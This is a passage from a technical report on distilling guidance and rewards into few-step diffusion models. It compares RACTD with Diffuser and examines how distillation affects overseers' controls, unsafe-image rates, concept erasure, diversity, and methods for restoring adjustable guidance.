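L_jump compares one long jump with a short solver step by the teacher followed by a jump from there. The result is a flow map. L_data keeps the output close to the recorded actions. In the last part, s is the current state and a is the first of the 16 actions, the only one the return model scores. In the locomotion tasks, the planner executes the first action and plans again.

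Duan and colleagues tested the planner on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for simulated robots, where a return of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The Diffuser returns are those Janner and colleagues reported.

| | Diffuser (guided) | RACTD (distilled) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed while planning | Diffusion model, return model and guidance scale | Student only |
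| Denoising steps, locomotion | 20 | 1 |
| Time per action, one-legged hopper | 0.644 s | 0.015 s |
| Return on the same hopper task | 93.6 | 109.5 |
| Average return, nine locomotion tasks | 77.5 | 96.4 |
| Denoising steps, large maze | 256 | 1 |
| Time per plan, large maze | 5.57 s | 0.05 s |
| Average return, three mazes | 119.5 | 133.4 |

On the hopper task, the student can choose about 67 actions per second, 43 times as many as Diffuser, which can choose between one and two. A factor of 20 in this speedup comes from using fewer steps. The rest probably comes from the different network and from generating only actions, whereas Diffuser also generates states. The abstract's figure of 142 is the student's speedup over its own teacher, which needs 80 evaluations and 2.134 seconds per action. The teacher has the higher return, at 114.2.

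The reward's contribution to these returns is harder to determine. On the hopper task in the table, a student distilled without the reward (λ = 0) scored only 50.8, so the reward more than doubled the return. But the teacher scored 114.2, and Duan and colleagues do not explain why a student trained only to copy it should score less than half as much.

RACTD sets the reward weight λ to 0 on two of the nine locomotion tasks. On one of these, the hopper task with a mixture of medium and expert recordings, the student scored 120.2 against Diffuser's 103.3. In the mazes, an ordinary 100-step diffusion model with no reward averaged 132.6. Distilling to one step without a reward lowered the average to 123.4, and adding the reward, as RACTD does, raised it to 133.4. Much of the advantage over Diffuser therefore seems to come from a better base model, while the reward makes up for the loss from using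 fewer steps. Steering the same teacher with the same return model during sampling would be the cleanest test, but the published comparisons don't include it.

The reward weight also needs careful tuning. On the hopper task with λ = 0.8, the final student scored 108.3 (the 109.5 in the table belongs to the best checkpoint during training). Other weights gave these returns:

| Reward weight λ | Return |
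|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8 |
| 0.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 |
| 0.7 | 108.4 |
| 0.8 | 108.3 |
| 0.9 | 85.4 |
| 1.0 | 100.9 |
| 1.5 | 50.5 |
| 2.0 | 17.0 |

At a reward weight of 1.5, the student is no better than one trained without a reward, and at 2.0 it is much worse. Duan and colleagues explain that a large weight lets the reward dominate the other two losses and makes training unstable. If the scale of a guided planner is too high, its operator can lower it before the next plan, whereas each row here took a separate training run. A good weight for one task also doesn't carry over to another, and Duan and colleagues chose weights ranging from 0 to 3.0 for the nine tasks.

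L_data is essential, since the return fell to 1.5 when its weight was 0. This fits the Gaussian example above, in which a loss that only compares neighbouring outputs lets the reward's shifts accumulate. But the experiment doesn't show whether the student would also have failed without a reward.

Duan and colleagues also tried putting the reward into the teacher. On the hopper task, this scored 96.2 with a student trained without the reward and 96.0 with one trained with it. Rewarding only the student scored 109.5. They recommend a teacher without a reward because it preserves the full range of recorded behaviour, some of which may be useful in new situations. A developer can also reuse that teacher for a new task by training another return model and distilling another student. With RACTD, the developer has to run training for each such change, whereas a Diffuser user can make it between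 two plans.

### A route planner with a collision penalty

An invented example shows what this means in operation. A delivery robot in a warehouse has two routes. The short one takes 60 seconds and passes through a busy aisle, where the probability of a collision is 2%. The long one takes 80 seconds, with a collision probability of 0.1%. The planner's return estimate is

J = −(travel time in seconds) − k · (probability of a collision),

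where the penalty k is the delay, in seconds, that the operator would accept to avoid one collision. Suppose the recorded trips use both routes equally often, and the planner samples exactly from the tilted distribution with α = 10. The results for two values of k are:

| Penalty k | J, short route | J, long route | Trips on the short route | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −70 | −80.5 | 74% | 15 |
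| 2,000 | −100 | −82 | 14% | 4 |

If the planner uses guidance, the operator can raise k from 500 to 2,000 on a day when visitors are in the building, and the next plan will take the change into account. The operator can also replace the collision estimator if it misses glass doors. Neither change requires retraining the diffusion model, but both are this easy only if travel time and collision risk are separate terms. Diffuser's return model is a single network that predicts the total return, so changing the penalty would require retraining that network, though not the diffusion model.

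Suppose a developer has distilled the planner with k = 500. The student chooses the short route on 74% of trips, and it has no input for k unless the developer provided one during training. Changing the penalty in the return model has no effect, because the student does not use that model. To get the behaviour of k = 2,000, the developer must train again, which requires the teacher, the return model and the training data. An operator who has only the student must add a control outside it.

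One such control generates several routes and uses a collision estimator to reject the risky ones. It works only if the student still proposes safe routes. With α = 10, four proposals include the long route about 70% of the time. If the developer had distilled the reward more strongly, with α = 2, the student would choose the short route on 99.5% of trips, and four proposals would include the long one only about 2% of the time.

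## What an overseer loses when the guidance term is gone

An overseer is anyone who has to check or correct a model's behaviour, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or the operator of a robot. If guidance is a separate term, the overseer can do the following without training anything:

1. Lower the scale, or switch the term off.
2. Compare outputs with and without the term, starting from the same noise.
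3. Reverse the term, so that the sampler moves toward what it normally avoids. With a collision penalty, this would produce the routes that the collision estimator considers most dangerous, and the operator could check whether they really are.
4. Replace the term with a better one.
5. Test the term on its own.

Generating samples from the same noise with and without extra guidance shows how the guidance term changes each one. In the Gaussian example with y = 1, a deterministic sampler and starting noise z scaled to variance 1, the sample ends at 1 + z without extra guidance and at 2 + 0.5z with w = 3. A start at z = −1 moves from 0 to 1.5, while a start at z = 2 ends at 3 both times. Two batches with independent noise would show only that the mean rises and the variance falls.

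Image safety offers a good example of replacement. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third branch to CFG that describes unsafe content, and steers away from it. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) keeps this branch but sets its strength at each step from the predictions for the prompt, the empty prompt and the unsafe content. On one set of adversarial prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity 80% of the time without protection, 48% with SLD and 9% with the improved version, all with the same model weights. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly lets users edit the examples that define an unwanted concept, although each new concept needs some calibration.

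Auditors already test the guidance term on its own to find memorised training images. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) measures the size of the text-dependent part of the noise prediction. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) computes this size from the predictions for the prompt and for an empty string, and a large value suggests the model has memorised an image for that prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) also uses the angle between the two predictions at low noise. All these tests need a reliable unconditional branch, which produces the prediction for the empty string.

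### Which operations survive

The table below is based on analysis of the designs described so far, not on measurements. It assumes that the overseer has the released model but not the teacher, and that the adapter comes as a separate file.

| Operation | Scale-conditioned student | Fixed-scale student | Removable adapter | Reward-trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the scale | Yes, within the training range | No | Yes, within the training range | No |
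| Switch the term off | Only if training included w = 1 | No | Yes, exactly | No |
| Compare with and without it | Approximately, if w = 1 works | No | Yes | No |
| Reverse it | No | No | Yes, with CFG on the base model | No |
| Replace it | No | No | Yes, on the base model | Only by further training |
| Test it on its own | Partly, by comparing two scales | No | Yes | Only if the developer releases the reward model |

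Unlike most other scale-conditioned students, models trained with guidance-free training still let users reverse the guidance term or use a negative prompt. If a reward-trained student has a guidance scale, that scale does not control the reward.

Having a copy of the teacher would restore most of these operations. But a student trained by distribution matching may not produce the same image as the teacher from the same noise, so comparing their outputs would not isolate the effect of guidance.

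An overseer can still add a new control to a student, though the old guidance remains in the model. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained small adapters on Stable Diffusion XL, each changing one attribute, such as a person's age or smile, and attached them to four distilled versions without retraining. The smile adapter changed the CLIP score by 19.7% on the original model and by between 14.0% and 33.5% on the students, so it worked on all of them, but with varying strength.

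Controls that work during sampling don't transfer as well to few-step models. *VSF* (2025) reports that classifier-free guidance is incompatible with many of these models, which therefore run without negative prompts. *AdaEraser* (2026), a method for removing objects from pictures, leaves more visible artefacts on a four-step model, probably because it relies on attention patterns that develop over many steps.

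No published study appears to have directly measured how well overseers can carry out these operations before and after distillation. The closest evidence is on the safety of few-step students and how well developers can remove unwanted content from them.

### Unsafe images from few-step students

Developers often assume that a student is about as safe as its teacher. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026), for example, states that its students largely inherit their risks from the teacher, because distillation adds no new abilities or training data.

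In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) tested this assumption on two pairs of models. The first pair was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its distilled version, Turbo. The second was FLUX.1-dev and a version they distilled themselves with a consistency-based method called SCFM, because Black Forest Labs has not disclosed the teacher of FLUX.1-schnell. They generated five images for each of 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and ran two automatic detectors on the images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and SD-Checker compares each image with a list of unsafe concepts.

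| Model | Steps | Unsafe images, NudeNet | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in five, NudeNet | Unsafe images, SD-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% |

Both students produced about 30% more unsafe images than their teachers, as measured by NudeNet. The FLUX student did so even though Ziv and Sharif had filtered explicit images out of its training data.

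Stronger guidance may explain part of the difference. Ziv and Sharif ran the FLUX student at a guidance scale of 5 and its teacher at 3.5, the recommended setting for each model. The prompts were requests for nudity, so stronger guidance would tend to produce more of it. The guidance scale distilled into SD3.5 Turbo is not public, so stronger guidance could also be a factor there. A comparison at equal scales would separate the effect of guidance from that of few-step training.

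The pattern also doesn't hold for all unsafe content. On prompts about violence, the FLUX student was again worse than its teacher (59.7% unsafe against 54.6%), but SD3.5 Turbo was better than its teacher (56.4% against 62.3%). *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that consistency distillation can reduce the memorisation a student inherits from its teacher. Safety tests of a teacher are therefore a poor guide to its student, which may be more or less safe.

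### The effect of step count

Ziv and Sharif also varied the number of steps without changing the models' weights. They generated 200 images from a single suggestive prompt, reusing the same starting noises for every step count, and measured the images' CLIP similarity to the word "nudity". The similarity rose from 0.239 to 0.261 when they cut FLUX.1-dev from 50 steps to 8, and from 0.231 to 0.248 when they cut SD3.5 Turbo from 8 steps to 1.

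On the 1,000 prompts, cutting FLUX.1-dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its NudeNet rate from 25.6% to 28.1%. SD3.5 Large's rate rose only from 24.3% to 24.9%. Rates also tended to rise in models that developers had already modified to suppress nudity, in one case from 8.2% to 10.0%. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the model was less safe with fewer steps. Most of the changes are small, but 16 steps is still four times what the students use, so the experiment can't show how much of the students' higher rate comes from fewer steps.

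### Weaker concept erasure

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces something, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. A widely used loss called ESD trains the model's prediction for the unwanted concept c toward

v_u − η(v_c − v_u),

where v_c and v_u are the velocity predictions of a frozen copy with and without the concept, and η is a positive number. This is the CFG formula with w = −η. ESD thus distils negative guidance into the weights for one concept, and it needs the difference between the two branches to know which way to push.

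Ziv and Sharif applied three erasure methods to teachers and students. ESD and EraseAnything both use this loss, while UCE edits the layers that process the prompt and does not use the difference. The table gives NudeNet rates on the same prompts, including FLUX.1-schnell, whose teacher is unknown:

| Model | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 24.3% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
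| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 22.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 21.1% |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 27.8% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 23.5% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 18.2% |

With every method, each student remains less safe than its teacher, but part of that gap existed before erasure, so the share of unsafe images that each method removes is a better comparison. ESD removed 78% on FLUX.1-dev, 74% on FLUX SCFM and only 24% on FLUX.1-schnell. EraseAnything removed 39% on SD3.5 Large and 7% on Turbo. UCE, the method that doesn't use the difference between the branches, removed 24% on SD3.5 Large and 30% on Turbo. It isn't very effective on any model, but it works about as well on the students as on the full-step models. This supports Ziv and Sharif's suspicion that something is wrong with the students' v_c − v_u.

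They also trained the EraseAnything adapter on the teacher, where the difference is still intact, and then attached it to the student. This made the student safer than erasing it directly or erasing the teacher before distillation, but not as safe as the erased teacher. The method also requires the teacher's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

### The difference between the two branches after distillation

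If absorbing guidance were the only change, the difference would be easy to predict. Suppose the student's conditional prediction equals the teacher's guided one, and its unconditional branch is unchanged. Then the student's difference is

[v_u + w(v_c − v_u)] − v_u = w(v_c − v_u).

The difference between the student's predictions with and without the prompt points the same way as the teacher's and is w times as long at every noise level. Concept erasure could then compensate by using a smaller η. In a memorisation test, a student distilled at w = 7.5 would give every prompt a score 7.5 times as high, so the auditor would have to raise the threshold by the same factor.

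Ziv and Sharif measured the real differences for the concept "nudity" on 1,000 noised photographs. A cosine similarity of 1 means two differences point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Student and comparison model | Cosine similarity | Length relative to the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX SCFM and FLUX.1-dev | 0.64 | About 1.4 times |
| SD3.5 Turbo and SD3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2–3.9 times |
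| FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev | 0.07 | 2–5 times |

The differences are longer, as predicted, but they also point in a different direction from the teacher's. The cosine between the two is 0.30, so only about 9% of the squared length lies along the teacher's direction. The increase in length also varies with the noise level, whereas the simple prediction is a constant factor.

The comparison with FLUX.1-schnell is particularly hard to interpret because FLUX.1-dev may not be schnell's teacher and already contains distilled guidance. The reported lengths imply that Ziv and Sharif ran FLUX.1-dev at w = 3.5 for this comparison, so schnell's difference is 2 to 5 times as long as dev's, which guidance had already lengthened.

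FLUX.1-dev and FLUX SCFM take the scale as an input, so the predicted length can be tested directly. Raising w from 1 to 3.5 in FLUX.1-dev lengthened the difference from 17.8 to 64.1, a factor of 3.6. Raising it from 1 to 5 in FLUX SCFM lengthened it from 18.6 to 90.2, a factor of 4.8. Both factors are close to the prediction, but the unconditional branch also changed. With an empty prompt, a perfect student's output would not depend on w. In one high-noise range, the average length of FLUX.1-dev's empty-prompt output grew from 728 to 754, so the output must have moved by at least 26 on average. That is more than the difference of 17.8 at w = 1, which is an average over all noise levels, so the two branches seem to have shifted together.

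Ziv and Sharif conclude that absorbed guidance is a main cause of the degraded direction. Their evidence supports this for the direction's length but barely for its rotation, since raising w in FLUX.1-dev changed its cosine similarity with FLUX.1-schnell only from 0.055 to 0.068. If the extra length harmed erasure, training the erasure at w = 1 should help, but when they tried this with EraseAnything, the rate of unsafe images rose from 8.2% to 13.8% on FLUX.1-dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% on FLUX SCFM. The rotation is a more plausible cause. It could arise because few-step students predict long jumps instead of local directions, or because distillation changes the unconditional branch without training it directly.

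A second possible cause is fragility. Small changes to the weights altered SD3.5 Turbo's predictions 2.3 times as much as its teacher's, and FLUX.1-schnell's 4.4 times as much as FLUX.1-dev's. FLUX SCFM was about as stable as its teacher, yet EraseAnything still worked less well on it, so fragility can't be the whole explanation. Speed and erasure seem unlikely to conflict directly, because the weight updates for the two goals were almost perpendicular. Ziv and Sharif describe this analysis as diagnostic and leave the full causal explanation open.

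Their own erasure method, DICE, keeps the ESD loss but trains it evenly across noise levels rather than concentrating on the highest ones, where the students' difference is most distorted. It also keeps the edited model close to the original student and reduces the network's attention to the unwanted word. DICE lowered the NudeNet rate from 32.3% to 3.2% on SD3.5 Turbo and from 23.5% to 4.6% on FLUX.1-schnell, with a small loss of image quality, but SD-Checker still flagged 43% of Turbo's images. Prompts optimised to attack the model still worked 45% of the time on the protected FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 88% without protection. Developers can therefore make a student considerably safer without access to its teacher, but they need a method designed for students.

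### The loss of variety

Few-step students also tend to produce similar images from different starting noises. Gandikota and Bau generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured how different the images looked on average. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.337, and its four-step student scored 0.264.

In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in four more students, all trained by distribution matching. Their measure compares features of images generated from the same prompt with different noise, and higher values mean more variety. They used a different version of the measure for the video model, so its values can't be compared with the others. The last column shows the effect of a small repair to the student's first step.

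| Model | Teacher | Four-step student | Student with repaired first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.328 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.234 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 0.501 | 0.337 | 0.429 |

The teachers in this table also use guidance, so the students have lost variety beyond what guidance costs.

Most of this loss of variety occurs in the first step. Gandikota and Bau examined the finished image implied by each intermediate prediction and found that their students settled the composition in the first step, while the original model took about 30% of its steps. When they used the original model for the first step and the student for the other three, variety rose to 0.350, slightly above the original's. In a similar experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Tang and colleagues replaced only the first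 student step with the teacher's steps over the same interval. Variety rose from 0.214 to 0.312, 91% of the gain from replacing further steps as well. The student's later steps can evidently preserve variety if the first step supplies it.

Guidance strength in that first step also affects variety. Gandikota and Bau got the most variety when the original model ran its step with almost no guidance. Tang and colleagues trained their repair to imitate the teacher's first interval at different guidance scales, and variety fell from 0.313 at w = 1 to 0.287 at w = 10. This drop probably understates the effect of guidance, because the teacher is set to run without guidance for the noisiest part of that interval.

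The training loss may contribute too, because distribution matching penalises a student for generating images that are unlikely under the teacher, but not for leaving out images that the teacher would generate. Tang and colleagues mention this tendency but don't measure how much it contributes.

The repair adds a small set of constants to the network during the first step only. Users can remove this term or choose its strength when sampling. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a strength of 1.5 raised variety to 0.319, and reversing the repair lowered it to 0.182, below the unrepaired student. Scores from models of human preference fell slightly as variety rose.

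*The Devil is in the Prompts* notes that a memorised prompt gives nearly identical images whatever the starting noise. A few-step student also gives less varied images for ordinary prompts, so repeated images give an auditor weaker evidence of memorisation in the student than in the teacher.

### The case for a fixed model

Losing the adjustable term also has advantages, because a tester can examine a fixed model as people will use it. If users can choose among ten guidance scales and four step counts, there are 40 configurations to test, not counting negative prompts. The step-count results show that a setting meant for speed can change how often a model produces unsafe images, so testing only the default isn't enough. A student that produces similar images from different noises may also need fewer samples per prompt. But its developer has to fix the number of steps as well as the guidance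 scale, since users can often still change the steps.

A fixed model also prevents users from turning a safety term down. With an open model, anyone can delete a separate safety term from the sampling code or reverse its sign. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its method for avoiding an unwanted condition could also amplify it, but adds that existing models and guidance methods already allow this. Removing a protection from the weights takes more effort, and how much more depends on what the erasure did. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that steer a model away from a concept from those that destroy its knowledge of the concept. A separate guidance term can only steer, so the base model keeps the ability to produce the content.

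A separate term can still work poorly. On a second set of adversarial prompts, SLD reduced the share that produced nudity only from 96% to 88%, and it worsened FID on ordinary captions from 25.0 to 36.5. The improved version from *Decoupled Safety Control* reduced the share to 17%, with an FID of 32.7. ESD, which changes the weights, left it at 63%, with an FID of 27.4. These results don't show that either a separate term or changed weights work better in general. A reward network can be just as unreliable. If a collision estimator misses glass doors, for example, raising its weight will not make the robot avoid them. Running the network separately lets an overseer see its scores but doesn't explain them.

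Whether an adjustable term is worth keeping depends largely on who can adjust it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can lock the term for customers and still let auditors switch it off, though this takes extra computation. Once the weights and sampling code are public, anyone who can switch the term off for a test can also leave it off. For a warehouse robot, the operator who wants to raise the collision penalty is usually also responsible for the robot's safety, so an adjustable term is more useful and less likely to be deliberately misused.

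## Ways to restore or keep an adjustable guidance scale

How much control an overseer can regain over a student depends on the available resources. Some methods need only a student that still gives a sensible prediction for an empty prompt, while others need further training or the original model. Rescaling, retraining and mixing with the base model can weaken the guidance or reward that training built into the weights. Negative guidance inside the attention layers and new rewards only add a second adjustable term, and switching it off leaves the student with the same built-in guidance as before.

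### Rescaling the student's own branches

Write w' for the scale that a student has absorbed and s_student for its prediction with the prompt. If its unconditional branch s_u is intact, the difference s_student − s_u is w' times the original guidance term. Dividing it by w', multiplying by the desired scale w and adding the result to s_u gives

s_w = s_u + (w/w')(s_student − s_u).

This is ordinary CFG on the student, with w/w' as the setting, so any setting below 1 weakens the guidance.

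*Target-Driven Distillation* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule in a different but equivalent form. It runs CFG on the student at the desired scale, then averages the result with the unconditional prediction, using fixed weights. The student samples in four to eight steps and absorbed a scale of 3.5 in the paper's 1 + w convention, so w' is 4.5 in this report's notation. The factor w/w' is then 0.22 for w = 1 and 1.56 for w = 7. Dividing by 3.5 instead would give 0.29 and 2, which is 29% too much guidance at both settings. For Stable Diffusion, the Diffusers library skips the second pass at any setting of 1 or below, so a user who enters 0.22 gets the fully guided student.

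The rule needs a reliable s_u, which most few-step training neglects. Wang and colleagues replaced 20% of the captions with empty ones during distillation, and for those examples they ran the teacher without guidance. In an ablation, they ran CFG on one student trained this way and another trained without empty captions. The first student's example images had fewer artefacts.

An inaccurate unconditional branch does the most harm when the user tries to remove guidance. If the student's prediction for an empty prompt is off by e, the rescaled prediction is off by (1 − w/w')e. This error is zero at w = w', but if w' = 4.5, setting w = 1 to remove guidance leaves 78% of e.

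Few-step sampling adds an error of its own, because the derivation treats the student's outputs as local predictions when they are really jumps. The Gaussian example shows how large the error can be. Take y = 1 and a perfect student that absorbed w' = 3, and rescale every jump to w = 1:

| Number of jumps | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| 2 (through noise level 1) | 0.82 | 1.12 |
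| 4 (through levels 2, 1 and 0.5) | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Correct result for w = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rescaling removes a little too much guidance, but with four jumps the result is close. With one jump it would probably fail on real images, because the output would be a weighted average of two finished pictures, with most of the weight on the one made without a prompt.

Wang and colleagues also applied the rule to students that never trained on empty captions, including one of the *Phased Consistency Models*. They reason that distillation taught these students nothing new about the empty prompt, so the old unconditional branch should be roughly intact. Their example images have richer content after rescaling, but they report no scores. Rescaling may not fully correct these students, because it changes only the length of the difference between a student's branches, and Ziv and Sharif found that this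 difference can also point in a different direction from the teacher's.

When the unconditional branch is sound, rescaling weakens the absorbed guidance without training or a teacher, but it requires a second forward pass per step.

### Negative prompts inside the attention layers

Ordinary CFG with a negative prompt often fails in few-step students. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a many-step model, the predictions for the positive and negative prompts stay similar because both start each step from the same unfinished image and change it only slightly. A few-step student changes the image so much in each step that the two prompts lead to different pictures, and extrapolating from one through the other produces artefacts. *VSF* gives an example from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, run with four steps and a scale of 2.8, using a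 prompt that described a Canadian winter landscape and the negative prompt "lake". The lake stayed in the picture, and the trees became heavily oversaturated.

Both papers move the subtraction into the network's attention layers, where the prompt influences the image. In such a layer, each patch of the image sends out a query, compares it with a key for every word of the prompt, and receives a weighted average of the words' values. With Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values and d for their dimension, the layer's output is

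Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

Normalized Attention Guidance, or NAG, computes this output once for the prompt (Z⁺) and once for the negative prompt (Z⁻). It then takes these steps:

1. Extrapolate: Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻), where φ is the strength.
2. For each patch, compare the size of Z̃ with that of Z⁺, measured as the sum of absolute values. If Z̃ is more than τ times as large, shrink it to that limit.
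3. Blend the result with Z⁺, giving it a weight of α and Z⁺ a weight of 1 − α.

The rest of the network processes a single set of image features, so there are never two finished pictures to combine. The last two steps also limit the damage from a large φ. In any one layer, guidance can change a patch's features by at most α(1 + τ) times their original size. In an ablation without these steps, quality fell rapidly once φ exceeded 5.

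Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 5,000 COCO captions, always with the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry". Four of them were:

| Model | Steps | CLIP score, without and with NAG | FID, without and with NAG | ImageReward, without and with NAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NitroSD-Realism | 1 | 31.8 → 32.4 | 26.2 → 24.0 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 4 | 31.4 → 32.0 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 1.03 → 1.10 |
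| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 8 | 31.4 → 31.8 | 30.0 → 29.8 | 0.94 → 1.12 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 25 | 30.9 → 31.5 | 31.0 → 28.1 | 1.07 → 1.17 |

Every measure improved on all seven models. In a user study on FLUX.1-schnell, votes for NAG exceeded votes against it by 34 percentage points for visual appeal and 25 points for matching the prompt. How much time NAG saves over CFG's full second pass depends on the architecture. On FLUX models, NAG adds 87% to the time per step, compared with 100% for CFG. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it adds only 43%, compared with 95% for CFG.

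These scores show that NAG improves general quality, but they don't measure how well it removes a particular object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that NAG sometimes fails to suppress a concept completely. This may be because it uses the same φ for every patch, whether or not the unwanted object is about to appear there.

Value Sign Flip, the method that *VSF* introduces, adjusts the strength for each patch. It puts the words of both prompts into one attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

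Z = softmax(Q(K⁺ ⊕ K⁻)ᵀ/√d) · (V⁺ ⊕ −αV⁻),

where ⊕ joins two lists and α now sets the strength of the negative prompt. The keys keep their sign, so a patch that is turning into a lake still matches the word "lake" and receives its reversed value. If W is the share of a patch's attention that goes to the ordinary prompt, the formula equals W · Z⁺ − α(1 − W) · Z⁻. A patch of sky that gives 5% of its attention to "lake" is almost unaffected, while a patch of water that gives it 50% changes a great deal.

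Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process image and text in one sequence, so the reversed values could also affect the prompt's text. For these models, Value Sign Flip keeps a second, unreversed copy of the negative prompt and uses masks so that the reversed copy affects only the image.

*VSF* tests removal directly, with 200 pairs of prompts in which the unwanted item is an essential part of the subject, such as a bicycle without wheels. A multimodal language model judged whether each image showed the subject, whether it left out the unwanted item, and how good it looked:

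| Method | Subject present | Unwanted item absent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 0.990 | 0.195 | 0.968 |
| NAG, standard settings | 0.993 | 0.220 | 0.968 |
| NAG, tuned for removal | 0.975 | 0.320 | 0.901 |
| Value Sign Flip, tuned for quality | 0.980 | 0.420 | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, tuned for removal | 0.870 | 0.545 | 0.952 |
| CFG on a 28-step model | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.956 |

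At its standard settings, NAG hardly does better than no negative prompt. Value Sign Flip does better than CFG on a many-step model, but even its strongest setting fails almost half the time. The benchmark comes from the same paper as Value Sign Flip, and its examples are unusually hard. In a small human evaluation, with 10 prompts and two images each, Value Sign Flip also scored higher on removal (0.55, against 0.25 for the NAG version tuned for removal). But people rated its quality at 0.82, below standard NAG's 0.90, whereas the language model had ranked Value Sign Flip higher on quality.

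Another option is to leave the student model unchanged and edit the finished image. *VSF* tested this by prompting an editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, to remove the unwanted item. This approach scored 0.488 on removal but took 55 seconds per image, compared with 3 seconds for Value Sign Flip.

NAG and Value Sign Flip restore negative prompts, so an overseer can compare a student's images with and without one. Neither method lowers the guidance scale distilled into the student. Both methods also give every user of an open model the same control, and Chen and colleagues warn that making specific visual traits easier to suppress could help people make deepfakes.

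### Reversing the guidance distillation of FLUX.1-dev

A more thorough option, which requires training, is to turn the distilled model back into one that works with ordinary CFG. The developer nyanko7 tried this with FLUX.1-dev in *Flux-dev-de-distill*. The method swaps the roles in Meng and colleagues' procedure, so the teacher, FLUX.1-dev, takes the scale as an input, while the student has no such input and runs CFG.

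The model card describes the training objective in words. Written as a formula in the manner of Meng and colleagues, it is

L = E[ ‖D_u(z_t) + w(D_c(z_t) − D_u(z_t)) − D_dev(z_t, c, w)‖² ],

where D_c and D_u are the student's predictions with and without the prompt, D_dev is FLUX.1-dev's prediction, and w varies between 1 and 4. The student starts from FLUX.1-dev's weights, except for the layers that process the scale. At w = 1 the D_u terms cancel, so FLUX.1-dev's output at that setting teaches the student its conditional prediction. At higher settings, the way FLUX.1-dev's output changes with w teaches the student what D_u has to be.

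The unconditional branch is therefore an extrapolation from w = 1 down to w = 0, a setting that the training never shows. If FLUX.1-dev's output is not a straight line in w, no pair of branches can match it at every scale. Nobody outside Black Forest Labs can compare the recovered branches with the originals either. (Whether data of this kind determine the two branches uniquely is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

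The student can't become less guided than FLUX.1-dev at a setting of 1. Ziv and Sharif's measurements suggest that this setting adds roughly no guidance, because raising it to 3.5 made the difference between the branches 3.6 times as long. If a setting of 1 still added some guidance, the factor should have been smaller than 3.5.

Training took about 12 hours and 6,000 updates with 32 images each, or about 1.3 passes through the 150,000 training photographs. The model card shows images from distilled guidance and true CFG side by side but reports no FID, prompt-following score, or error in matching FLUX.1-dev's predictions. It is therefore hard to say how accurate the reversal is or whether it stays accurate at scales above 4.

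If the fit is good, this method weakens the absorbed guidance and restores negative prompts. But it requires the second pass that the original distillation removed. Users also need a modified sampler, because the model doesn't work with the standard Diffusers pipeline.

### Mixing a reward-trained model with its base

An absorbed reward has no unconditional branch to subtract, but the base model can take that role. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, run the base model and the reward-trained model side by side and combine their scores:

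s = s_base + w(s_trained − s_base).

At w = 0 this is the base model, and at w = 1 it is the trained one. Values in between weaken the reward's effect, and values above 1 strengthen it. The difference s_trained − s_base acts as the guidance term. Extracting a relative reward from two models also starts from this difference.

To see what w does, suppose that training succeeded exactly, so that the trained model samples p(x) · exp(r(x)/α). At zero noise, the combined score belongs to a density proportional to

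p(x)^(1−w) · [p(x) · exp(r(x)/α)]^w = p(x) · exp(w · r(x)/α).

This is again a tilted distribution, with α/w in place of α. Setting w = 0.5 should therefore have the same effect as retraining with α twice as large, and the user can choose w for each image.

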